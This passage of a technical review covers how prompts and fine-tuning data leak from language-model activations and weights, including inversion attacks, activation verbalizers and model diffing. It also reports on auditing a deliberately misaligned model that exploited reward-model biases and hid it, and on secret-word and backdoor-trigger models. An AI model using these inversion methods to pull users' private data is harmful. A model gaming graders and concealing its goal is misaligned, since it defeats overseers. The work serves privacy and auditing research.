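The new method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps, it recovered 97.5%, though the search could then cover a fifth of the vocabulary. As an attack, it is worse than SIPIT. SIPIT recovered all of 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the best version of the new method recovered 96% of the same prompts at 30.6 seconds per token.

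The study's more useful finding is that an attacker can tell whether recovered text is correct without seeing the original, which attackers who reconstruct training photographs from weights cannot do. After choosing a token, the attacker can run it through the model and measure how far the resulting hidden state is from the observed one. For correct recoveries, the total mismatch stayed around $10^{-11}$. A wrong token caused a jump that spread to every later position, and by the end of the prompt the mismatches for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

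Most of the errors were in very common words. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 came at the start of a word, and "the", "and" and "of" were among the most frequent. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words' embeddings being so close together that a tiny error is enough to select a neighbour. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the method recovered these almost perfectly. The exact-match rate can therefore understate the privacy loss, since a prompt with one wrong "the" counts as a failure even if the attacker has recovered a patient's name.

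### Recovery does not depend on training

All the text recovered so far came from queries to the model. Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether recovery is affected if the model was also trained on the text. They ran SIPIT on 100-token sequences, with 50 from GPT-2's training data, 50 from Wikipedia, which was not in the training data, and 50 made of random tokens. SIPIT recovered every sequence exactly. The random sequences were the fastest, at 107 seconds on average, and the training passages were the slowest, at 146.

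The theorem holds even before training, when the weights are random and unrelated to any text. Even an untrained model's hidden states identify the prompt, so recovering a passage from hidden states is no evidence that the model memorised it.

The theorem compares two prompts in one model with fixed weights, so it does not show that the weights store training text. Showing that the weights determine the training data would require comparing models trained on different data. That is a separate problem, and the work on images suggests it is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that stored hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the prompts.

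### Activations computed on training records

During training, the model's inputs are training records, so anyone who can read the activations at that point can try to invert them to recover those records.

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, tested recovering text from hidden states in a system that splits a model's layers among several computers. Each computer runs its own layers and passes the activations to the next. A user fine-tunes a public model on private text using this system. One participant follows the rules, so nothing looks wrong, but keeps a copy of the activations it receives.

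The curious participant has the public model from which fine-tuning started, but not the private text or the current weights of the earlier layers. It runs Wikipedia text through the public model's early layers and trains a decoder to recover the text from the resulting activations. Then it applies the decoder to the activations it copied. This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers only slightly. Dai and colleagues compared activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning and found them almost identical in the early layers, with cosine similarity close to 1.

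In the experiments, the third of six computers tried to recover private text from hidden states. The text included made-up personal details, and the researchers counted a detail as recovered only if every letter and digit was correct, ignoring spaces and punctuation. For comparison, they tried two attacks that prompt the fine-tuned model. One supplies the person's other private details and asks for the missing one, and the other trains input vectors to extract the details. The table gives the better of the two results for each model.

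| Model | Phone numbers, from activations | Phone numbers, by prompting | Emails, from activations | Emails, by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 25% | 0% | 55% | 4% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 42% | 1% | 62% | 18% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 16% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

The gap is large, but it isn't a clean measure of marginal leakage because the two kinds of attack differ in both method and timing. The curious participant captures each record as the model processes it, while the prompting attacks depend on what the model has memorised afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned for five passes over the data to make the activations change as much as possible. This should also have made memorisation more likely, but prompting still recovered little.

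The attack can recover training records from their hidden states in the same way it recovers queries, even if the model hasn't memorised them. The same risk arises after training, for example if an auditor runs a client's fine-tuning data through the finished model and saves the activations.

The decoder did best on details with a familiar form. It recovered at least 95% of birthdays on all three models, but only 3% to 22% of Bitcoin addresses, which are long strings of random characters. A decoder relies partly on what text usually looks like, which doesn't help with a random string. SIPIT checks every candidate against the model, so it doesn't have this weakness, and random sequences were the ones it recovered fastest. But SIPIT needs the weights that produced the states. In this setting the attacker has only the original public version of the earlier layers, so the changes from fine-tuning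 would act as noise, possibly more than SIPIT can tolerate.

The attack also depends on the decoder's architecture matching the model's. When Dai and colleagues used a different architecture for the decoder, it still worked on the public text but became almost useless on the private text for Bloom and LLaMA. A participant can usually work out the right architecture from the layers it runs. The participant's position in the chain also matters, because recovery was less accurate when the activations came from later layers.

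## Tools that describe activations in words

An auditor usually has the prompt already, so recovering it word for word has little use. The auditor doesn't have the model's interpretation of the prompt, such as who the model took the user to be. Several recent tools use one language model, trained for the task, to describe another model's activations in words. These *activation verbalizers* are much less exact than SIPIT, which recovers a prompt token by token, but they can produce statements that appear nowhere in the prompt. Some of those statements come from the model's training, and some are false.

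### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, which researchers train to work as a pair. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its own prompt and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and estimates the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the reconstruction error

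$$\mathcal{L} = E\left[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate and the average runs over activations from a large body of text. The description is the only link between the two halves, so anything the verbalizer leaves out is lost to the reconstructor.

The formula does not require $z$ to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

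The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. Training makes the better descriptions more likely, and a penalty helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

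$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{E\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

Descriptions can be false even when the score is high, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "doctor" and "lawyer" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. The score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake every doctor for a lawyer and vice versa.

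The verbalizer could also score well by quoting the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that it sometimes quotes whole sentences, though its descriptions aren't mainly quotation. They point out that a description can't reproduce a whole training text, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. A short prompt, however, could easily be quoted in full within that limit.

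Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the overlap between descriptions and source text for autoencoders built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With one activation as input, the shared run averaged 2.8 tokens. With activations from 12 consecutive positions, it averaged 11.2 tokens, long enough for a full name and a date of birth. Giving a verbalizer more positions may therefore turn it from a summarising tool into a partial inversion attack.

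### Oracles that answer questions and metamodels that write examples

An *activation oracle* takes in activations and answers questions about them, such as "Is this person a doctor?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the text that produced the activations. Predicting the earlier tokens is a form of inversion. The trained oracle can also answer questions about the difference between two models' activations.

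Asking an oracle questions suits an attacker who wants one particular fact, but the answers are less trustworthy because the question suggests what to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might just give a plausible answer. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian without that cue is better evidence.

A third kind of tool writes new text instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, introduced these metamodels (models that interpret other models) in November 2026. Their metamodel receives a direction $v$, which is a list of numbers as long as an activation, and writes a text $x$ that should make the target model's activations point the same way. Its score is

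$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$ of the new text, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. The metamodel first learns from pairs of directions and texts, and then from reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. Anyone with the target model can check the result by running the text through it, whereas a description from an autoencoder or an oracle has no such direct test.

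This is close to what Mahendran and Vedaldi did with photographs, except that a trained model writes the reconstruction instead of a search finding it. As with photographs, a good match may differ from the original. In one example, the prompt described a woman who stopped receiving letters after a telegram and kept a ration book in a drawer. The metamodel wrote about a woman whose man didn't come back from the war, and who kept his coat in the closet and put the letters in the drawer. It correctly named the war, which the prompt only implied, and kept the letters and the drawer, but it added the coat. Someone who saw only the output would learn the situation but couldn't tell which objects were in the prompt.

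### Traits, themes and false details

Verbalizers can reveal things about a writer that the text never states. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts by people of known age, English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and prose from three historical periods, and removed documents that revealed the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the writer's age, native language or period, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The activations evidently contained inferences about the writer that were missing from the model's answers when it worked from the text.

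Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so an attacker who has the text would learn more by giving it to a strong model than by reading a small model's activations. The additional leakage from the verbalizer matters when an attacker has obtained the activations without the text.

Names, quotations and other specifics are much less reliable than traits and themes. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and that false claims were usually related to the text's subject. The rate of false claims was substantial and barely changed during training.

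Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn despite these errors, using about 95 real chatbot conversations for each of two open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent false ones that changed one or two claims. A judge ranked the accounts using an autoencoder's description as evidence. On the scoring scale, 0% is how well the judge ranked the accounts with shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, methods that used the descriptions or the activations scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. But a language model judge reading the descriptions scored only 12% at telling the true account from the altered ones, and about 25% for the other model, Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation.

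A person who obtained such descriptions could probably match many of them to conversations on a list of candidates, but couldn't rely on them for a diagnosis or a date, because the tools can invent plausible details (*confabulation*). This limits leakage, but less than it seems to. The missing details may still be in the activations, where a more exact method such as SIPIT could find them, and an attacker can filter out many of the errors.

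In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had an oracle name the secret word that a model was hiding, and 46.6% of its answers were correct. When they sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were correct, though only 19.4% of the cases remained. As with membership inference, an attacker could therefore find a minority of reliable answers even when the average accuracy is poor.

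Developers are also trying to remove confabulations, which cause problems for auditors too. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) scores verbalizers partly by how well the proper nouns and numbers in their output match those in the source text. This is a sensible measure of quality for an auditor, but on a private prompt it also measures leakage, because names and numbers often identify a person.

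False details can harm people as well as protect them. Suppose a company deletes a patient's message but keeps a description of the model's activations, and the description names the wrong illness. Someone who read the file later could not correct the mistake without the original message. Repeated sampling would not catch every such error, since 11 of the 194 answers in the example above would be wrong even though the samples agreed.

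An accurate description can also contain a false claim about someone, because the model itself may be mistaken. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder appears to have described the model's state correctly, but the model had based its view of the user on spurious cues. An auditor needs to know about such a belief, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a record of the user's nationality.

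### The text-inversion objection

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) question whether verbalizers reveal anything about the model. A verbalizer might just recover the prompt from the activations and answer from its own general knowledge. If so, an auditor who already has the prompt would gain nothing.

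They tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% accuracy. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct text from activations, and answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With activations from every token, this method roughly matched the verbalizer on most of the tasks.

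One objection to verbalizers, the tools that describe activations in words, is that they may work by recovering the prompt instead of interpreting the model. A verbalizer that does this is also a privacy risk, because it exposes users' queries to anyone who can give it the activations. If a verbalizer's descriptions go beyond the prompt, some of what it discloses may come from the training data. The objection therefore affects whose data is at risk, that of users or of people in the training data, more than whether any data is at risk.

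Li and colleagues also tested whether verbalizers could reveal knowledge that the target model could only have learned in training. They fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then asked verbalizers about those people. The verbalizers got none of the answers right, even when the researchers had first trained one on similar biographies. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, reached 25% accuracy from the activations, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the training information that the verbalizers failed to express.

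Later tools have done better. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 invented people, with 500 synthetic biographies and interviews for each person. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a person's name, and the oracle read the activations and answered questions about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Recovering the prompt would not have been enough to answer these questions. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time on the open models. But this test was easier than Li and colleagues' hardest one, because the attributes were ordinary things such as pizza.

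An attacker would have had little use for the oracle here, because the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly. Access to the internals helps more when direct questions don't elicit what a model has learned.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, making twelve in all. One copy of each model was trained to hint at "moon", another at "ship" and the third at "snow", without ever saying the word. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The researchers read the activations with published verbalizers made for the original models. A copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

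Text inversion can't explain this result, because identical prompts led to three different answers. The result also means that an attacker who obtains a privately fine-tuned version of a public model may not need to train a new verbalizer. It is less clear whether internal access was necessary. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks. The black-box method was to start a sentence such as "The secret is..." and let the model finish it.

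Verbalizers still miss some of the information that activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tried to find the secret words of models fine-tuned only on the secret-word game, in the version that let the models give hints. An oracle trained on the original model's activations found the word 94% of the time. One trained on the fine-tuned model's activations found it 35% of the time, although the researchers had expected it to do better. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. Activations may therefore be unsafe to publish even if a verbalizer's descriptions of them contain nothing personal.

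### What descriptions reveal about training data

In the case of the Russian answers, auditors used a description of activations to find faulty training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether auditors could succeed without the training data.

One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included made-up documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders that help train language models. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents said graders reward this. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting grader errors.

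According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the autoencoder. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study directly, even on a prompt as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

This is attractive where the training data is private, because a developer could let auditors investigate a model without showing them anyone's records. For now it is a poor substitute for searching the data, since at least 85% of the attempts failed. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. The autoencoder did help agents that had to search the full training data, because they otherwise tended to look in the wrong part of it.

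The same ability limits what a developer can keep secret by withholding the data, since someone with the model and a suitable verbalizer may be able to learn what the data was about. But the source of the leak can be hard to locate. Both halves of this autoencoder began as copies of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's mention of the Oxford study may have come from its own weights rather than the target's activations. A company that releases such a verbalizer also releases a model that has learned from the private data. The secret-word experiment of Torrielli and colleagues avoids this ambiguity, because their verbalizers had never been trained to keep those secrets.

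So far, these tools have mostly recovered general information. Karvonen and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on data written as if every user were the same gender, and their oracle could identify that gender from prompts that didn't mention it. The gender, like the subject of the Oxford documents, is a property of the dataset as a whole.

Arbitrary strings appear harder to recover than ordinary words. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small changes to a model's weights so that a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "Norway" or a three-digit code, caused an unusual response. Each change included a direction that detected the trigger, which they gave to the metamodel. It named the word in 69% of samples but never named the code. The 69% counts only the sign of the direction that worked better, and the figure falls to 35% when both signs are counted. If the pattern holds more widely,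 these tools will expose the topic of a private dataset more easily than an account number in it.

No one appears to have published a test of whether a verbalizer can reveal a particular training record that is absent from the input, or show that the record was in the training set. The experiment with invented biographies comes closest, but each invented person appeared in 500 documents, far more than most real people would in a fine-tuning set, and the oracle recovered single attributes, not passages of text.

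To test the risk to individual records directly, researchers could plant made-up records in a fine-tuning set, some once and others many times. They would then prompt the model with only a name and compare the verbalizer's output with the model's answer when asked for the record. They would also need to run the verbalizer on a copy of the model trained without those records, to separate recall from guessing. The existing evidence supports a risk that verbalizers reveal themes and repeated facts from training data, but the risk to individual records will remain unknown until someone runs such a test.

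### Corpus passages shown as examples

One common interpretability practice exposes text without reconstructing it. To find out what a feature of a sparse autoencoder represents, researchers scan a large body of text and read the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They often publish these passages next to the feature's label. The passages are exact copies, so any private information in them is exposed as written, with no chance that a tool confabulated it.

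The privacy risk of these tools depends on the text they scan. Passages from public web pages are already available, although sorting them by topic makes them easier to find. Showing passages from private conversations or medical notes would disclose them to every reader. Rare features could be the most revealing, because the passages shown for a feature that responds to an unusual illness might come from only a few patients' notes.

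Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern about how these tools succeed in audits. In earlier work on the same misaligned model, agents could find its hidden motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but not with one trained on text that lacked the made-up documents. The tool may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. If so, the same kind of search could find sensitive documents by their meaning.

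Metamodels could replace real passages, because they can write new examples of text that activates a feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' metamodel wrote eight texts for each of 512 features, and at least one text activated the feature in 89% of cases. The generated texts were less useful for explaining what the features meant. Descriptions that a language model wrote from them matched only 38% of other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages.

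Generated examples may also contain private text. In the first stage of its training, the metamodel learned to reproduce the corpus passages that most strongly activated each feature in a set, so it may have memorised some of them. Anyone who publishes generated examples to protect a private corpus should first check them for copied passages.

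## Fine-tuning data revealed by comparing two models

The verbalizers described so far mostly read one model at a time, so traces of fine-tuning are mixed with everything the model learned earlier. When a developer fine-tunes a public model and releases the result, anyone can run the same text through both versions and subtract their activations. This removes what the two models share and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning. Auditors call this *model diffing* and use it to look for hidden objectives. An attacker could use it to learn what a private dataset was about.

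### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how little effort this can take. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model and its fine-tuned version and recorded the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference:

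$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the $N$ passages, and $h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\mathrm{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Simple tools can interpret the direction of the average, even though the passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

One tool turns the direction into tokens. The researchers wrote a prompt that lists several words, each joined by an arrow to a copy of itself, and ends with a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$ and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to predict words that match the inserted activation. For a small model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the most likely token was "Culinary".

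The other tool is *steering*, which adds the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models as they answered 20 everyday requests, adding as much of the direction as they could while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model began a document titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to the same request with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

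The researchers named the whole procedure the *activation difference lens* and tested it on 33 models fine-tuned from seven others, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts, typically from 40,000 made-up documents of about 500 tokens each. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had come to favour cats after training on sequences of numbers.

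A language model then graded the 20 most likely tokens at each position for relevance to the fine-tuning subject. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the type of model. The share was much lower when the researchers read either model's average activations alone instead of the difference between them. The researchers also converted the steered answers and the fine-tuning texts into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity. Steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers from the same model. They left the cat model out of this test because its training data was only numbers.

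### What the difference adds to questioning the model

Minder and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the one needed to measure marginal leakage. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. One version of the agent received the tokens and the steered answers. The other received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but could ask the original and fine-tuned models many more questions of its own. A grader given the correct answer scored each attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means the agent identified roughly the right subject, and a score of 4 or more requires specific details.

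| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The researchers describe this as more than twice the success at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times the success at identifying specific details. The second ratio is fragile because it probably depends on one or two lucky runs by the agent that could only ask questions. With 33 models, a single success would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model.

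The size of the gap also depends on the model running the agents. With a weaker version of GPT-5, the agent limited to questions identified the broad objective for only 12% of the models, while the agent with activation differences identified it for 97%. A better interrogator than GPT-5 would probably narrow the gap. Questioning already worked well on the guessing-game models, whose answers openly revealed that they had been trained to play the game.

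### Subjects and formats, but no individual records

Most of the recovered information was general, as the grades show. The cake documents contained exact claims, such as baking at 450°F and using a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. In the example Minder and colleagues print, the agent earned a 3 for correctly describing technical baking instructions full of scientific terms. For the false-fact models, a 4 required stating about a quarter of the key facts in general form, or a tenth of them exactly.

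In replies to comments on an earlier online post about the work, the researchers described adding the cake direction to the original model, which had never been trained on the false documents. The model began writing scientific-sounding documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. The direction therefore seems to encode the subject and style of the data, while the specific claims remain in the fine-tuned weights.

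The cat model shows why the output should not be treated as a copy of the data. Its training records were lists of numbers, but the tokens in the lens's output included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The lens recovered an effect of training that nobody could have seen by reading a single record.

None of the 33 models was trained on records about real people, and the similarity scores measure meaning and style, not copying. The method would probably also miss information about individuals. If a model recalls a patient's diagnosis only when a prompt mentions that patient, the diagnosis should have almost no effect on activations for the opening words of random web pages, and averaging over 10,000 pages would dilute any effect.

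Steering could still expose a record indirectly. It pushes the fine-tuned model towards writing documents like the ones it trained on, and if the model has memorised any of them, it might reproduce one. To test this, researchers would need to search the steered text for long exact matches with the training data, and compare the number of matches with the number in text from ordinary prompts.

### Why the traces are so strong

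Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cake, the model can reduce its error a little by representing cake whatever the input, and there are no documents on other topics to penalise this.

They tested the explanation by removing the habit. With $P$ as the projection onto the average difference, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with

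$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

This restores the original model's value along the one direction $\bar{\delta}$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the overfitting account is right, the change should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened in two of the three small models tested. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents but didn't improve on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had changed that model so much that replacing activations along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

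The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to include training text that isn't about cake. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web passage for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Mixing in other data can weaken what a model learns from fine-tuning, and it does not always remove the traces. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces at the lowest mixing ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the training data for the harmful-advice models, agents with access to the activation differences still outscored agents that could ask 50 questions.

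Later work suggests that mixing hides the signal from this particular method more than it removes it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues run unrelated text $x$ through both models and take the difference

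$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}$ and $\ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' scores for that token. At each position they note the tokens whose scores rose most, and then count which tokens make the list most often. A cake model might raise the score of "cake" after a sentence about tax law, though not by nearly enough to say it.

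This simple count found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data, and it helped the agent make better guesses. For one model fine-tuned on cakes and computer code, a clustering step separated the two subjects. It also found a group of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the made-up documents.

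The result complicates the argument that access to internals is what matters. Activation differences add a lot to what an agent learns from a model's text, but the full list of output scores may reveal even more than the activations. Anyone who downloads the weights can get both the activations and the scores, but an outsider who sees only the text of the answers can get neither.

### Differences described in words

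Researchers can also give a natural language autoencoder the difference between two models' activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried this in October 2026 in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. It wasn't obvious that it would work, because these autoencoders train only on activations from a single model, and a difference between activations may not resemble those.

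The researchers therefore began with arithmetic on the activations for single words. They computed about 30,000 analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to published verbalizers for four open models. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer (here, "queen"), and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Subtracting activations seems to subtract meaning, at least for simple relationships.

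They then tested guessing-game models, with 20 secret words for each of the four open models. In the earlier experiment with "moon", "ship" and "snow", verbalizers had found such words in a fine-tuned model's own activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations first, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. The best positions were usually in the fixed text before the user's message, such as the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. An attacker would therefore not need a clever prompt or any text generated by the fine-tuned model.

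Some of these successes were false. The word "book" appeared in the verbalizers' descriptions of nearly every model, so finding it in the descriptions of the "book" model proves little. Most of the other secret words appeared much more often in descriptions of their own model than in descriptions of other models.

Because the original model is public, an attacker can also fine-tune copies of it with known secrets and train a verbalizer to name them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with six secret words and some analogies, then tested the verbalizer on seven models with different secrets. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

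Broader fine-tuning subjects were harder to describe. The table gives average grades, on the same 1 to 5 scale, for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice. The questioning agent could send the models five prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Questioning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
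| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

All three internal methods beat questioning, but the autoencoder did worst of the three on average. Its descriptions usually opened with a label for the type of text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The label recurred in almost every description, and the agent took it to be the main finding.

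### Public texts that explain a change in weights

Someone with both sets of weights can also try to reconstruct the fine-tuning data from the weights themselves. Under plain gradient descent, the total change from the original weights $W_0$ to the fine-tuned weights $W_f$ is a sum of gradients on the fine-tuning records. Haim and colleagues used a related fact to reconstruct training photographs by gradually adjusting pixels. This is harder with text because words can't be adjusted slightly.

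Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid the problem by choosing existing texts instead of writing new ones. They look in a public collection for a set $S$ of texts that would have pushed the weights in the right direction:

$$\max_S \; -\sum_{x \in S} \nabla L(x, W_0)\cdot(W_f - W_0)$$

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. Taking the highest-scoring texts works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates that would all move the weights in the same direction. The researchers' method instead adds texts one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, and repeats the gradient calculation at several points between the two sets of weights. If the task needs labels, the fine-tuned model supplies them.

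In one test, the hidden data was a set of news articles sorted into four topics. The method chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000, and a new model trained on them sorted news with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on web documents and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of likely options for the next token, so lower is better. The chosen texts gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real data.

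These are good results for someone who wants to copy what a model can do, but they reveal much less about what was in the data. The chosen texts worked as substitutes for the real ones without being noticeably more similar to them than random passages were. Morris and colleagues also measured the distance between the embeddings of the chosen texts and those of the real ones. For the news data it was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. For the web documents it was 1.329, compared with 1.331.

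The privacy risk grows if the attacker's pool contains the real records, perhaps because of an earlier leak. Morris and colleagues mixed real training texts into the pool and found that the selection moved closer to the true dataset as the share of real texts rose from about 10% to 90%. Some of this improvement would occur even with random selection, because more of the pool is real data. A more informative privacy test would be a form of membership inference, in which a few real records are hidden among many similar ones and the researchers count how many the method picks out.

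### Why a narrow release is more exposed

A hospital or company that fine-tunes an open model and publishes the weights creates most of the conditions these methods need. The starting model is public, and the release notes will often name it. An attacker may not need the exact starting model. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, and the agent did about as well, even though the differences between the models also included the effects of chat training.

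The data is also likely to be narrow, perhaps thousands of letters from one department in one format, and small enough that each letter noticeably affects how the weights change. Morris and colleagues point out that language models can easily memorise datasets of the size used for fine-tuning, even if they lack the capacity to memorise all their earlier training data.

The developer of a broadly trained model is less exposed to this method. If it never publishes an earlier version, outsiders have nothing to compare the model with. If it does, the difference reflects training on so many subjects that no single one stands out. Minder and colleagues compared three public chat models with their base versions and found no clear trace of the chat data. The one apparent exception was a few Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which reveal very little.

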